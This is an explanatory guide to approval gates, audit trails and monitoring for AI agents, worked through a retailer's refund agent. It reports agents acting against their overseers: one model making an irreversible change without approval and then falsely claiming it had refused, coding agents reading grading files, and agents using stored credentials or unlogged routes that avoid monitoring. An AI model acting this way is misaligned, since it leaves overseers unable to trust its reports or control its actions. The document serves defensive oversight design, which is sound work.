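The approval must then apply to that exact request, and only once. Otherwise a reviewer might approve $480 and the executor send a later version for $4,800. One way to enforce this is:

1. The gate computes a hash of the held request, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes.
2. The gate saves the reviewer's decision with the hash, the reviewer's name and an expiry time.
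3. Just before execution, the executor computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. The gate applies the refund rule again, because a clerk may have refunded the order in the meantime.
5. The executor marks the approval as used and sends the request.

If the reviewer wants to refund $400 instead, that is a new request with its own hash. Signed spending permissions apply a similar idea to purchases.

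The Australian Signals Directorate says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misapplies the returns policy will probably also classify the wrong refund as routine. The agent may request additional reviews but should not be able to waive any. The Australian Government's standard for its own agencies requires them to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and suggests documented routes for escalation.

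If individual users decide which actions may run, they may approve many that go beyond the agent's task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. An "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, so the retailer should use rules that allow or refuse the action in as many cases as it can.

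### The cost of approval, and whether it becomes a formality

If a person spent 90 seconds on each of the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time employees. If the gate holds only 3% of them, the reviews take an hour and a half:

```text
all refunds:   2,000 × 90 s = 180,000 s = 50 hours
3% of them:       60 × 90 s =   5,400 s = 1.5 hours
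```

Having people review every action might not be safer. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check using a model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

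Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the direction of the result fits other evidence. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled reviewers who become less reliable as requests pile up, and found that sending them every request was less safe than sending only some. That finding follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Anthropic's experiment supports.

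The objection that approval becomes a formality is therefore largely right for long runs of routine prompts, but weaker for rare and substantial decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of single permission prompts. Some of the rejections of plans surely reflect taste more than danger, but they show that people read the plans. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one bad refund request a month will be less alert.

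If one person reviews the retailer's 60 held refunds a day in a single sitting, even that number is enough to reach the range where Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. Dividing the refunds among several people or sessions adds no reviews. The retailer can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a policy-breaking refund that the executor will not run, and counting how often they refuse it. If they miss most of these, the remedy is to hold fewer refunds and make the rules stricter, since the caps work equally well at the end of a long shift.

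### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise companies

Both companies sell agents and published advice on using them in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's advice is *Zero risk isn't the job*, by its deputy chief information security officer (Clinton, 2026). Neither company relies on the model to follow its instructions. Both recommend giving agents narrow access, keeping credentials away from the model and having a person review especially consequential actions. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools.

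However, Clinton first asks whether the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written, while OpenAI first considers what the agent can affect, whether through an attack or a mistake. If the agent reads no such content, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents to be close to zero and recommends moving quickly. For the refund agent, which reads customers' messages, both approaches call for caution. For an agent that reads only internal data, OpenAI's approach is safer, because the agent can put a wrong date in an SQL statement without being attacked.

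Clinton gives the example of an Anthropic agent that helped handle technical incidents and read only internal logs and messages. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, without being told to, asked another agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the code before it went live, so no harm followed. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can access and do, because their beliefs about what the current model can do soon go out of date.

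The companies also differ on how far one model may check another. Anthropic now uses its automated check by default in place of most prompts, but still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI treats a reviewing model's output as advice, which should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Its checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, which covers the refund agent's three side effects. OpenAI does not require a person to do this check, so a fixed rule in the gate can do it for a $40 refund.

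## What each record must contain

When someone disputes a refund months later, the retailer has to rely on what it recorded at the time. The record needs fields that answer the questions an investigator will ask. For the $480 refund on order A-20417, there are eight.

| Question | What to record | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Customer's account, from the sign-in token | Whether the buyer or a stranger made the request |
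| Which software acted? | Versions of the agent, the model and its instructions | Whether a recent update caused the error |
| Under whose authority? | The policy or person that permits the payment | Who has to answer for it |
| What did the model request? | Tool name and arguments | Whether the model or the tool's code got the amount wrong |
| What did the gate decide? | Result, version of the rule, approver | Whether the rule was wrong or somebody went around it |
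| What ran? | The request as the executor sent it, with the reply | Whether the executor sent what the reviewer approved |
| What changed? | Values before and after | What to restore |
| What had the model been shown? | References to messages, documents and tool results | Whether it had the facts it needed |

Dana, the customer, can request a refund but can't authorise it. The retailer gives that authority to the agent, through its returns policy, and to the employee who approves larger refunds. A record with a single "user" field would probably name Dana and omit everyone responsible for the payment.

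In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) used a similar list of eight fields and tested how much separate fields help in finding failures. They planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. A text search for the check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy-decision field returned only the relevant entry. The team wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared its recorder only with a plain log, which a mature logging system would probably outperform.

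AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a shorter list: time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome. Those fields help an engineer find a failing agent, but the list omits the customer, the authority for the action and the old values.

### The records of the $480 refund

The retailer's software writes an intent record before an action runs, with the exact details of what it is about to do. It takes the effect record, which contains what actually changed, from the system that changed. Between the two come the gate's decision and the result of the execution. For the payment, the four records could look like this:

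```json
{"record": "intent", "run": "run-7f3a", "action": "act-2",
 "time": "2026-12-03T13:48:10Z",
 "requested_by": "customer-4471",
 "agent": "support-prod", "agent_version": "3.8.1",
 "model": "example-model-2026-10-14", "instructions": "support-v31",
 "authority": "returns-policy-v12",
 "tool": "create_refund",
 "arguments": {"payment_intent": "pi_7Kx", "amount": 48000,
               "reason": "requested_by_customer"},
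 "shown": ["message-881", "act-1-result", "returns-policy-v12"]}

{"record": "decision", "run": "run-7f3a", "action": "act-2",
 "time": "2026-12-03T14:02:05Z",
 "gate": "hold", "rule": "create_refund-v4",
 "condition": "amount > 20000",
 "approved_by": "employee-0093", "request_hash": "9c1e..."}

{"record": "execution", "run": "run-7f3a", "action": "act-2",
 "time": "2026-12-03T14:02:07Z",
 "credential": "stripe-key-support-agent",
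 "sent": {"payment_intent": "pi_7Kx", "amount": 48000,
          "reason": "requested_by_customer"},
 "reply": {"refund": "re_5Tn", "status": "succeeded"}}

{"record": "effect", "run": "run-7f3a", "action": "act-2",
 "time": "2026-12-03T14:07:00Z",
 "source": "stripe", "refund": "re_5Tn",
 "amount": 48000, "status": "succeeded"}
```

The run identifier links all the records for Dana's complaint, and the action identifier links the four records of one tool call. The last two records look like duplicates because nothing went wrong. The execution record contains Stripe's immediate reply, while the effect record contains the result of looking up the refund five minutes later. If the connection had timed out, the execution record would contain only an error, but the effect record would still show whether Stripe had issued the refund.

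The next action changes the order row. Its effect record contains the row before and after:

```text
column          before                  after
order_id        A-20417                 A-20417
status          paid                    refunded
amount_cents    48000                   48000
updated_at      2026-11-24 09:15:32     2026-12-03 14:02:09
```

An employee can restore the old status if the record includes it. The unchanged amount is also useful because it shows that the tool changed nothing else in the row. For the email, the retailer can at best record that the mail service delivered the message.

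The version fields matter because the retailer will probably have changed its software by the time anyone investigates an action. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank investigating months-old advice from its mortgage chatbot. The bank has to establish which model and instructions were in use at the time, and in many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, developers' logs and emails. The model's name alone may not identify the exact version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, so a record can show that a request for `gpt-4` was answered by `gpt-4-0613`.

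### When the database log contains only an account name

FlashDBA, a blog about databases, describes a regulator asking why a customer's credit limit changed. The audit trail shows three updates in a single transaction at 14:23:07, made under a service account, which is an account for software. An AI agent had made the changes using inherited credentials. The log records the old and new values but doesn't identify the agent or anyone responsible for it. A shared database account would cause the retailer the same problem as a shared Stripe key.

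The separate database account that limits the agent's rights also lets an accountant distinguish the agent's changes from the clerks', and a separate Stripe key does the same for payments. She still can't tell which customer asked for a change, or which of several simultaneous runs made it.

Access tokens can carry the missing identity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two common shortcuts that lose it. If the agent reuses the customer's token, the receiving system sees only the customer, and if it uses a fixed API key, the system sees only the software. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, has an extension called token exchange that avoids both:

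1. Dana signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent presents this token and its own credential to the retailer's login server.
3. The server issues a new signed token for the refund service, with both identities in it.

```json
{"sub": "customer-4471",
 "aud": "refund-service",
 "act": {"sub": "support-prod"}}
```

Here `sub` is the customer, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `act` is the agent acting for her. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common configuration mistake comes in the second step. The server has to check that Dana's original token was meant for the agent, but developers configure it to check that the token was meant for the service that will receive the new token.

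The executor normally connects to the database with an account, not with Dana's token, so it has to pass the run identifier separately. In PostgreSQL it can attach the identifier to the transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.run_id = 'run-7f3a';
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 'A-20417';
COMMIT;
```

A trigger (code the database runs whenever a row changes) can copy this value into the effect record. `SET LOCAL` expires with the transaction, so the next task to use the same connection is not recorded under Dana's run. The executor has to set the value itself, because an agent that can run any SQL could also write a false identifier. For Stripe, the executor can put the identifier in the refund's metadata.

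### Following authority through a sub-agent

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

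Token exchange can represent such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. If the support agent leaves the email to a sub-agent, the token for the mail service might contain:

```json
{"sub": "customer-4471",
 "aud": "mail-service",
 "act": {"sub": "mailer-1",
         "act": {"sub": "support-prod"}}}
```

The outer actor, `mailer-1`, makes the request, and the inner actor, the support agent, gave it the task. But the chain would look the same if the support agent had also passed on its power to issue refunds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the general point that recording who passed authority to whom does not reduce the authority at each step.

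The retailer therefore also needs a delegation record. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose one that lists the delegating agent, the receiving agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The entry for `mailer-1` would permit one email about order A-20417 within the next ten minutes. Software outside the model still has to enforce these limits. With the record, an investigator can tell whether the sub-agent exceeded its permissions or the support agent granted it too many.

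Even a complete chain of tokens doesn't establish who authorised the payment. *HDP* (2026), which proposes a separate record that travels with the task, notes that token exchange doesn't record the specific authorisation a person gave. In Dana's case, that authorisation is the employee's approval, which the retailer has to keep in its own decision record.

### What changed, but not why

FlashDBA's *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don't Guarantee It* argues that a log showing the agent, the customer and the approver still lacks the most important part, which is why the change was made. Databases record what changed, and for fifty years companies could find out why by asking the person who made the change. But an agent's decision depends on the text in the model's context, which is gone when the task ends.

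In the blog's example, an agent that handles supplier payments classifies an invoice as a duplicate and blocks the payment, although the supplier had resubmitted the invoice for a partly delivered order. The agent had permission to block the payment and broke no database rule, so the log shows a valid transaction.

FlashDBA is right about the database but too pessimistic about what a company can recover. A clerk's reasons were never in the database either. They were in emails, tickets and the clerk's memory, which fades. But a company can keep everything a model receives, because all of it is data. In the invoice case, the agent's context lacked the information about the partial delivery. Anyone could find that gap by comparing a record of what the model had been shown with the supplier's file, without knowing the model's reasoning.

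This is why the intent record for Dana's refund has a `shown` field. Its references must lead to the exact text the model received, because a link to "the returns policy" will open the current version, which may have changed since the refund. Storing the full context also lets the retailer repeat the decision in a test environment with the missing fact added. The same input can lead to different actions, so the retailer would need to repeat the test, perhaps twenty times, to see whether the fact tends to change the outcome. Whether its absence caused the original decision would still be an inference. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails in general establish the order of events but not that one event caused another.

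### What a stored reasoning text is worth

Many models also write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the problem before calling a tool. Companies can store this kind of text in AWS's "decision rationale" field. For the refund, it might read, "The machine arrived broken within 90 days, so the policy allows a full refund." An accountant would welcome that explanation, but it may not describe what led to the refund.

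Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by asking the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. A refund agent might similarly give in to a customer who threatens a bad review but cite only the returns policy.

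Other findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it covered only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning text tends to match the real process when the model needs the text to solve the task. That might be true of working out a partial refund across several discounted items, but probably not of a routine $40 refund. The same paper also cites work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. These results don't give an error rate for refund agents, but together they are reason enough not to accept the reasoning text as proof.

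The retailer can test an individual explanation with a method that *Position* (2026) describes for research. If the explanation gives the broken machine as the decisive reason for a refund, the retailer reruns the case several times with a working machine and everything else unchanged. If the agent still issues the refund, it must have had some other reason.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning text out of their records. They object that it varies between providers and versions and raises privacy problems, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Where the contract allows logging, leaving the text out seems too strict, because the retailer can search it for refunds based on a misread deadline. The search will miss refunds for which the model gave a different reason, so someone also has to compare the order dates with the policy. The text should go in a separate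 field, labelled as the model's output, so that no one mistakes it for a finding about what caused the action.

### The formats available

A shared format would save the retailer from inventing its own field names and make its records easier to combine with a supplier's. Four candidate formats exist, but none is a finished standard for this purpose.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI describe software in detail, with fields for the agent, its version, the conversation and the tool call. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they suit a developer tracing a fault better than an auditor, who needs to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development" and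 had no official release as of 21 August. A retailer that uses them should record which version it followed.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, are closer to an audit trail. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, the outcome and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and allows a tool's arguments only as a hash. The trail for Dana's refund would therefore omit the $480 figure, which the retailer would have to keep in a linked system. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, without the backing of an IETF working group, and the current version expires on 19 February 2027.

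Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft covers the person behind the agent, the chain of delegation and changes in permission. Its field names are placeholders, and it expires on 11 March 2027. On 6 July, the IETF declined a request for a session to form a working group, which might have turned the draft into a standard (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version in September.

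Ojewale and colleagues' scheme comes from research on how companies choose, train and deploy models. It is distinctive in recording human decisions, namely approvals, waivers of a rule and attestations (formal statements that something is true), as separate events. Suppose a manager suspends the 90-day refund limit for Christmas presents until the end of January. A refund on day 100 would look like a violation unless the trail also contained her waiver, with its reason and expiry date. The scheme exists as a paper and a small open-source library, which the team calls a proof of concept.

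| Needed for the refund | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Optional | Not in the examples | Yes |
| Customer who asked | Not among the AI fields | No | Yes | Free-form field |
| Approver | No | If a person intervenes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | Opt-in | Only as a hash | Not in the examples | Free-form field |
| Row before and after | No | No | Not in the examples | Free-form field |

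Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype has a field for such changes, but it is a research program of about 1,500 lines. For now the retailer would do best to build its records around the eight questions and translate them into a shared format once one is established. That translation is easy if the software has recorded details such as the approver's name, which nobody can add later.

### Secrets and personal data

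A record detailed enough to explain a refund can also expose the customer's personal data or the retailer's credentials. For each field, the retailer has to decide whether to store it in plain text, mask it, hash it or keep it elsewhere.

The record should never contain secret keys or access tokens. The execution record above contains only the name of the Stripe key, which is enough to find out what the key could do. Secrets can still get into the record through error messages, tool results or reasoning text, so the logging software should check every field for them. AWS advises removing personal data before the log is stored, because otherwise everyone who later reads the log has access to that data, which creates a data protection problem. The amount, order number and old status must stay readable for the audit trail to be usable, but an internal customer number can replace Dana's name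 and address.

A hash lets someone confirm later that a text is the original, although the record doesn't contain the text. Sharif's claim that such a hash can't be reversed holds for a long message, but not for data with few possible values. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern computer can hash them all and look for a match. For short values the retailer should use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation so that outsiders can't test guesses.

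Dana's complaint, the email to her and the reasoning text are worth keeping but too sensitive for the main record. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems keep such content in separate storage, with its own access rules, and put only a reference in the trace. Adding a hash to the reference shows whether anyone has altered the content since. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives only three keys. The other 997 entries are protected only while the retailer controls the master keys. If the separate storage is lost, the retailer can use the hash to prove that a message existed, but not to recover what Dana wrote.

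Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies receiving the same run identifier can link a person's activity across their services. The retailer can avoid this by sending Stripe and the mail service different random references and keeping the list that connects them to `run-7f3a` in its own system.

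## Where to capture the records and how to check for gaps

No single piece of software has all the information needed to answer the eight questions about a refund. The agent's loop has the text the model received, the executor has the request it sent, and only the database has the rows that changed. The retailer therefore has to capture records at several points and compare them, because usually the only way to find a gap in one record is to check it against another.

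### One statement, four outcomes

An employee asks an agent to close a dozen abandoned orders. Afterwards the tool's log contains the word "success" and this statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed'
WHERE status = 'pending' AND ordered_on < '2026-06-01';
```

That entry fits four quite different outcomes:

| Rows changed in `orders` | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The agent closed the orders the employee meant |
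| 40,000 | The date was wrong, and the agent closed live orders too |
| 0 | Nothing matched, which PostgreSQL does not treat as an error |
| 12 | The right orders closed, but a trigger also queued 12 cancellation emails |

PostgreSQL returns a row count with every update. If the executor records this count, the second and third outcomes become visible. The count excludes changes that triggers make to other tables, so the fourth outcome still looks like the first.

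Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, tested this gap on three database tasks. They left the approved SQL unchanged and used triggers to add a row, remove one or alter a value. A checker that reads the SQL text accepted all 27 faulty runs, although it had stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the text. The team's own system, EffectMatch, rejected all 27. It handles an update in four steps:

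1. It opens a transaction and runs the approved statement.
2. It forces any triggers that would normally wait for the commit to run immediately.
3. It collects a list of every write to the tables it watches, using recording triggers of its own.
4. It compares the list with the approved change and commits only if the two match.

The team planted these faults, so the figures don't show how common they are.

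### The framework, the gateway and the executor

The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, is the easiest place to start recording. It has the model's full context, so the `shown` field has to come from here. But the framework can't record what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a script, the framework records the command and its output, but not the files or databases that the script changed. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this kind of monitoring.

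The framework may also store its record where the agent can access it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that agents' own tools can modify the files that store their transcripts.

A transcript also contains the agent's account of its work, which may be false. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared the whole database before and after each of 2,128 runs by nine models. One task required a board's approval before an irreversible change. In 12 of 16 runs, the older model Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval and then claimed it had refused. A grader who relied on those claims would have counted the runs as safe. This seems to be a fault of particular models, since three others made the same false claim in only one of their 21 harmful runs.

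A log of executed calls would have exposed those false refusals. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) recommends keeping such a log and checking agents' answers against it. The agent can also check the system's state before it reports. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), such checks made final reports more accurate overall, but did not help a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

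A gateway is a server between the agents and their tools, so one installation covers every agent that connects through it. It is a good place for the policy gate, and it can record refused calls, which leave no trace in the systems behind it. It doesn't cover what a tool does internally or calls that bypass it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gateway called Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23 milliseconds or more to the slowest 1%. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the customer wouldn't notice the delay.

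The executor has the exact request, the name of the credential and the reply. It also attaches the run identifier that all later matching depends on. It can't record what database triggers did, or the outcome of a request whose reply never arrived. Recording here takes almost no time, but programmers have to build it into every tool or send all tools through one shared function.

### Inside the database

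A database offers three main ways to record what happened, and they differ in what they leave out:

| Method | Records | Leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit extension, such as pgAudit | Statements and the account that ran them, including reads | Old and new values of the changed rows | Large text logs on a busy database |
| Trigger | Each changed row, before and after | Reads, and changes made while the trigger is off | An extra write for each changed row |
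| Change data capture | Committed row changes, taken from the change log | Reads and cancelled changes | A second system to run |

For the retailer's effect records, a trigger is the simplest choice. It writes its entry in the same transaction as the change, so a fault in the trigger stops refunds but leaves no unrecorded changes. A row trigger writes one entry per changed row, so an update of 40,000 rows produces 40,000 entries. Row triggers don't fire when someone empties a table with PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command, which needs its own trigger.

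Change data capture is a better independent check. A separate program follows the database's change log and copies each committed change elsewhere, including changes made while somebody had switched the triggers off. It needs some preparation in PostgreSQL. By default, the log doesn't give this program the old values of ordinary columns, and the run identifier from `SET LOCAL` never reaches it. An administrator can fix the first problem with a table setting. For the second, the executor can write a short message into the log as part of the transaction:

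```sql
ALTER TABLE orders REPLICA IDENTITY FULL;   -- once, by an administrator

BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.run_id = 'run-7f3a';
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'action', 'run-7f3a/act-3');
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 'A-20417';
COMMIT;
```

Someone also has to watch the copying program. If it stops, PostgreSQL keeps the unread log files for it, and they can fill the disk unless an administrator has set a limit.

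### The operating system

When agents write and run their own programs, their actions need to be recorded below the framework, at the operating system level. The operating system handles every program start, file access and network connection, whether the agent acted directly or through a script.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded these events while a coding agent worked on 77 tasks, three times per task, with three different models. Among tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent also did something unrelated to the task in 18% and read the files used for grading in 7%. The unrelated activity was not necessarily harmful, but a test of the result would not have detected it.

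Bühler and colleagues found that this monitoring caused no significant slowdown. Zheng's team measured an average slowdown of 2.9% with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system.

Operating system records lack context. For the refund agent, they would show connections to Stripe and the database, but not the amount or the row. They also have no run identifier. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that other software has to pass stable identifiers into the tools' processes and logs. AgentSight instead uses three clues to infer which events belong to a run: which process started which, what happened within half a second of a model's response, and whether a filename or address from that response appears in the event. In one test, hidden text on a web page got an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the 521 events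 of that attack to 37 linked ones.

Monitoring only the shell misses some of what an agent does on the operating system. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that coding agents read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass the shell. They therefore recorded activity in both the shell and the built-in tools, and compared the files before and after each run.

### Routes that avoid the capture points

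All of these records can be accurate and still miss an action that took a route they don't cover. In the simplest case, the agent uses a credential stored in a file, as in the PocketOS deletion. The agent may also write a script that opens its own database connection, which is harder to foresee. Tools run by other companies can act outside what the Australian Signals Directorate calls the system's monitoring boundary. Agents also find routes that nobody planned. In a case disclosed by OpenAI and cited by Bühler and colleagues, an agent already had the right data locally but uploaded it to a public website to get an address that its browser tool could cite.

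Before an operation runs, Zhang and colleagues' system lists every route by which the executor could leave a lasting change. The operation can proceed only if every route is classified as one the system can observe or block. The system checks again just before the commit, in case someone has changed a permission in the meantime. For a small PostgreSQL operation, these checks raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

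A retailer can apply the same rule with ordinary tools. It lists every account that can write to the orders and refunds tables, removes those nobody needs, and gives each program that still needs access its own account, including a delivery company's tool that must write to the orders table. A firewall then accepts database connections only from known machines, which include the executor's machine but not the one where the agent runs scripts.

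If the retailer can't monitor a service from inside, it can only read the result back. Zhang's team tried this on GitHub, a software hosting site, by requesting each item again after changing it. The check caught all 40 cases in which they had separately altered a title. It could show that the title was wrong, but not which request had changed it.

### Matching changes to intents

Blocking routes reduces the gaps, but the retailer still has to find those that remain. Coverage is the share of real side effects for which a matching record exists. The count must start from the database's change log, because a list of the agent's own records can't include an action that the agent's software failed to record. A nightly program can do most of the work:

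1. Choose a period that ended at least an hour ago, so that late records have arrived.
2. Take every committed change to the agent's tables from the change log, and set aside those that the website and the clerks' software can account for with their own records.
3. Match each remaining change to an intent record by run identifier and action identifier. Check that the table, the values and the number of rows also fit.
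4. List the changes that have no intent, and the permitted intents that have no change.
5. Find a cause for every item on both lists and record it.

The core of steps 3 and 4 is a single query. Here `intents` has one row for each table that a permitted action is due to alter:

```sql
SELECT c.change_id, c.table_name, c.account, i.run_id, i.action_id
FROM changes c
FULL JOIN intents i
  ON  i.run_id = c.run_id
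  AND i.action_id = c.action_id
  AND i.table_name = c.table_name
WHERE c.change_id IS NULL OR i.action_id IS NULL;
```

If 10,000 changes remain after step 2 and 9,940 of them have a matching intent, the result is:

```text
coverage   = 9,940 / 10,000 = 99.4%
to explain = 10,000 − 9,940 = 60 changes
```

The 60 changes might divide like this:

| Changes | What the change log shows | Likely cause |
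|---|---|---|
| 31 | The agent's account, but no run identifier | A new tool doesn't set the identifier, or a script uses the agent's password |
| 18 | A run identifier, but no intent | The logging software lost the entry, or the tool acted without writing one |
| 9 | A table that the intent doesn't name | A trigger, or a deletion that spread to linked rows |
| 2 | A developer's account at 3 a.m. | An emergency repair, or an agent that found the developer's password |

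The last group is the smallest and the most urgent. Missing records are rarely a random sample, because an attacker or a misbehaving agent is likely to use an unrecorded route. The 99.4% figure is therefore reassuring only once someone has explained the other 0.6%.

The other list contains intents without a change. The statement may have matched no rows, the database may have rolled it back, or the executor may have crashed before sending it. A wrong setting may also have sent the change to the test database. These cases matter most when the agent has already told a customer that the work is done.

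Matching by run identifier alone can hide serious errors. If the agent meant to close 12 orders but closed 40,000, every change would still carry the right identifier, and adding those changes to the day's 10,000 would raise coverage to 99.9%. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, avoids this by specifying how many rows each task should add, update or delete, and treating any other change as a failure. The comparison also has to cover whole rows. In Khurdi's test, the benchmark's own checks passed 18 of 20 harmful runs by three models because they examined only two columns and the agents had altered others. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes similar misses in two more benchmarks, where the errors were visible only in the saved application data.

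The record of a matched change may still be incomplete. For example, it may include a database call without its arguments. Nian and colleagues therefore measure fidelity, the share of required fields that each record contains, as well as coverage. They also point out that a missing entry for a step, such as an approval, could mean that the step did not happen or that the software did not record it. Explicitly recording the start and end of each step may resolve this ambiguity.

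Payments, emails and reads need other sources. The retailer can download the day's refunds from Stripe and match them using the reference in their metadata. It can check emails the same way with the mail service's delivery list. Reads are harder to reconcile because they change no data, so an agent's lookup of a stranger's address would appear only in the gateway's record or an audit extension's log.

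### Recording each transfer of state

Reconciliation can confirm that an action happened as intended without explaining its cause. Suppose Dana had asked for a refund on the espresso machine but wanted to keep the grinder from the same order. In a long chat, the framework may replace her message with a summary that omits her request to keep the grinder. The agent then refunds both, and every record of the action matches.

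Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, address this kind of failure. The two Google engineers divide an agent's state among four stores: the model's current context, the session history, the long-term memory and the outside environment. They place an audit point wherever the surrounding software moves state between these stores or to another agent, which gives eight in all:

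| Transfer | What the record should make visible |
|---|---|
| Tool result enters the context | Where the text came from and how far to trust it |
| Software assembles the context | Which rules, tool descriptions and memories it loaded |
| Summary replaces older messages | Which of the user's conditions survived |
| Agent saves a memory | The source of the saved statement |
| Software merges memories | Whether the source label survived the merger |
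| Agent acts | The arguments, the approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Software restores an earlier state | Whether it restored every store |
| Agent delegates to a sub-agent | The task and permissions that it passed on |

Research that they cite suggests that the third transfer deserves attention, because summaries in one test kept on average only 17% of users' conditions.

The researchers tested the design on 240 multi-step sequences, half of them with a planted fault such as a lost condition or a reused approval. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faults. Records of all eight transfers caught 98.3% with no false alarms, and 91.7% when no model was used for checking. The comparison favours the design because the researchers planted the faults at the transfers it records. They acknowledge that it still needs testing with live models in production. Still, the result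 supports the narrower conclusion that even a perfect log of tool calls can't explain an error that began before the call.

Recording took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of record, and 82 microseconds for the check on summaries. Shah and Kathrotia cite Aegis's measured time of 8.3 milliseconds for content scanning, which searches the text for signs of attack. That is at least 100 times as long, but it includes a network round trip, so scanning accounts for only part of the difference. Checks that need another model call take even longer. A retailer can therefore log every event with little delay, but should reserve slower checks for the events that matter.

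An agent can still act through a channel that nobody logs, and an attacker can flood the software with events. The design's creators acknowledge both gaps.

### Are the logs too large to use?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies have a fair complaint about long, repetitive logs, but size is mostly a problem of what companies choose to store. Shah and Kathrotia offer this illustration:

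```text
512 bytes × 1,000 events = 512,000 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per run
0.5 MB × 1,000,000 runs a day = about 0.5 TB per day
```

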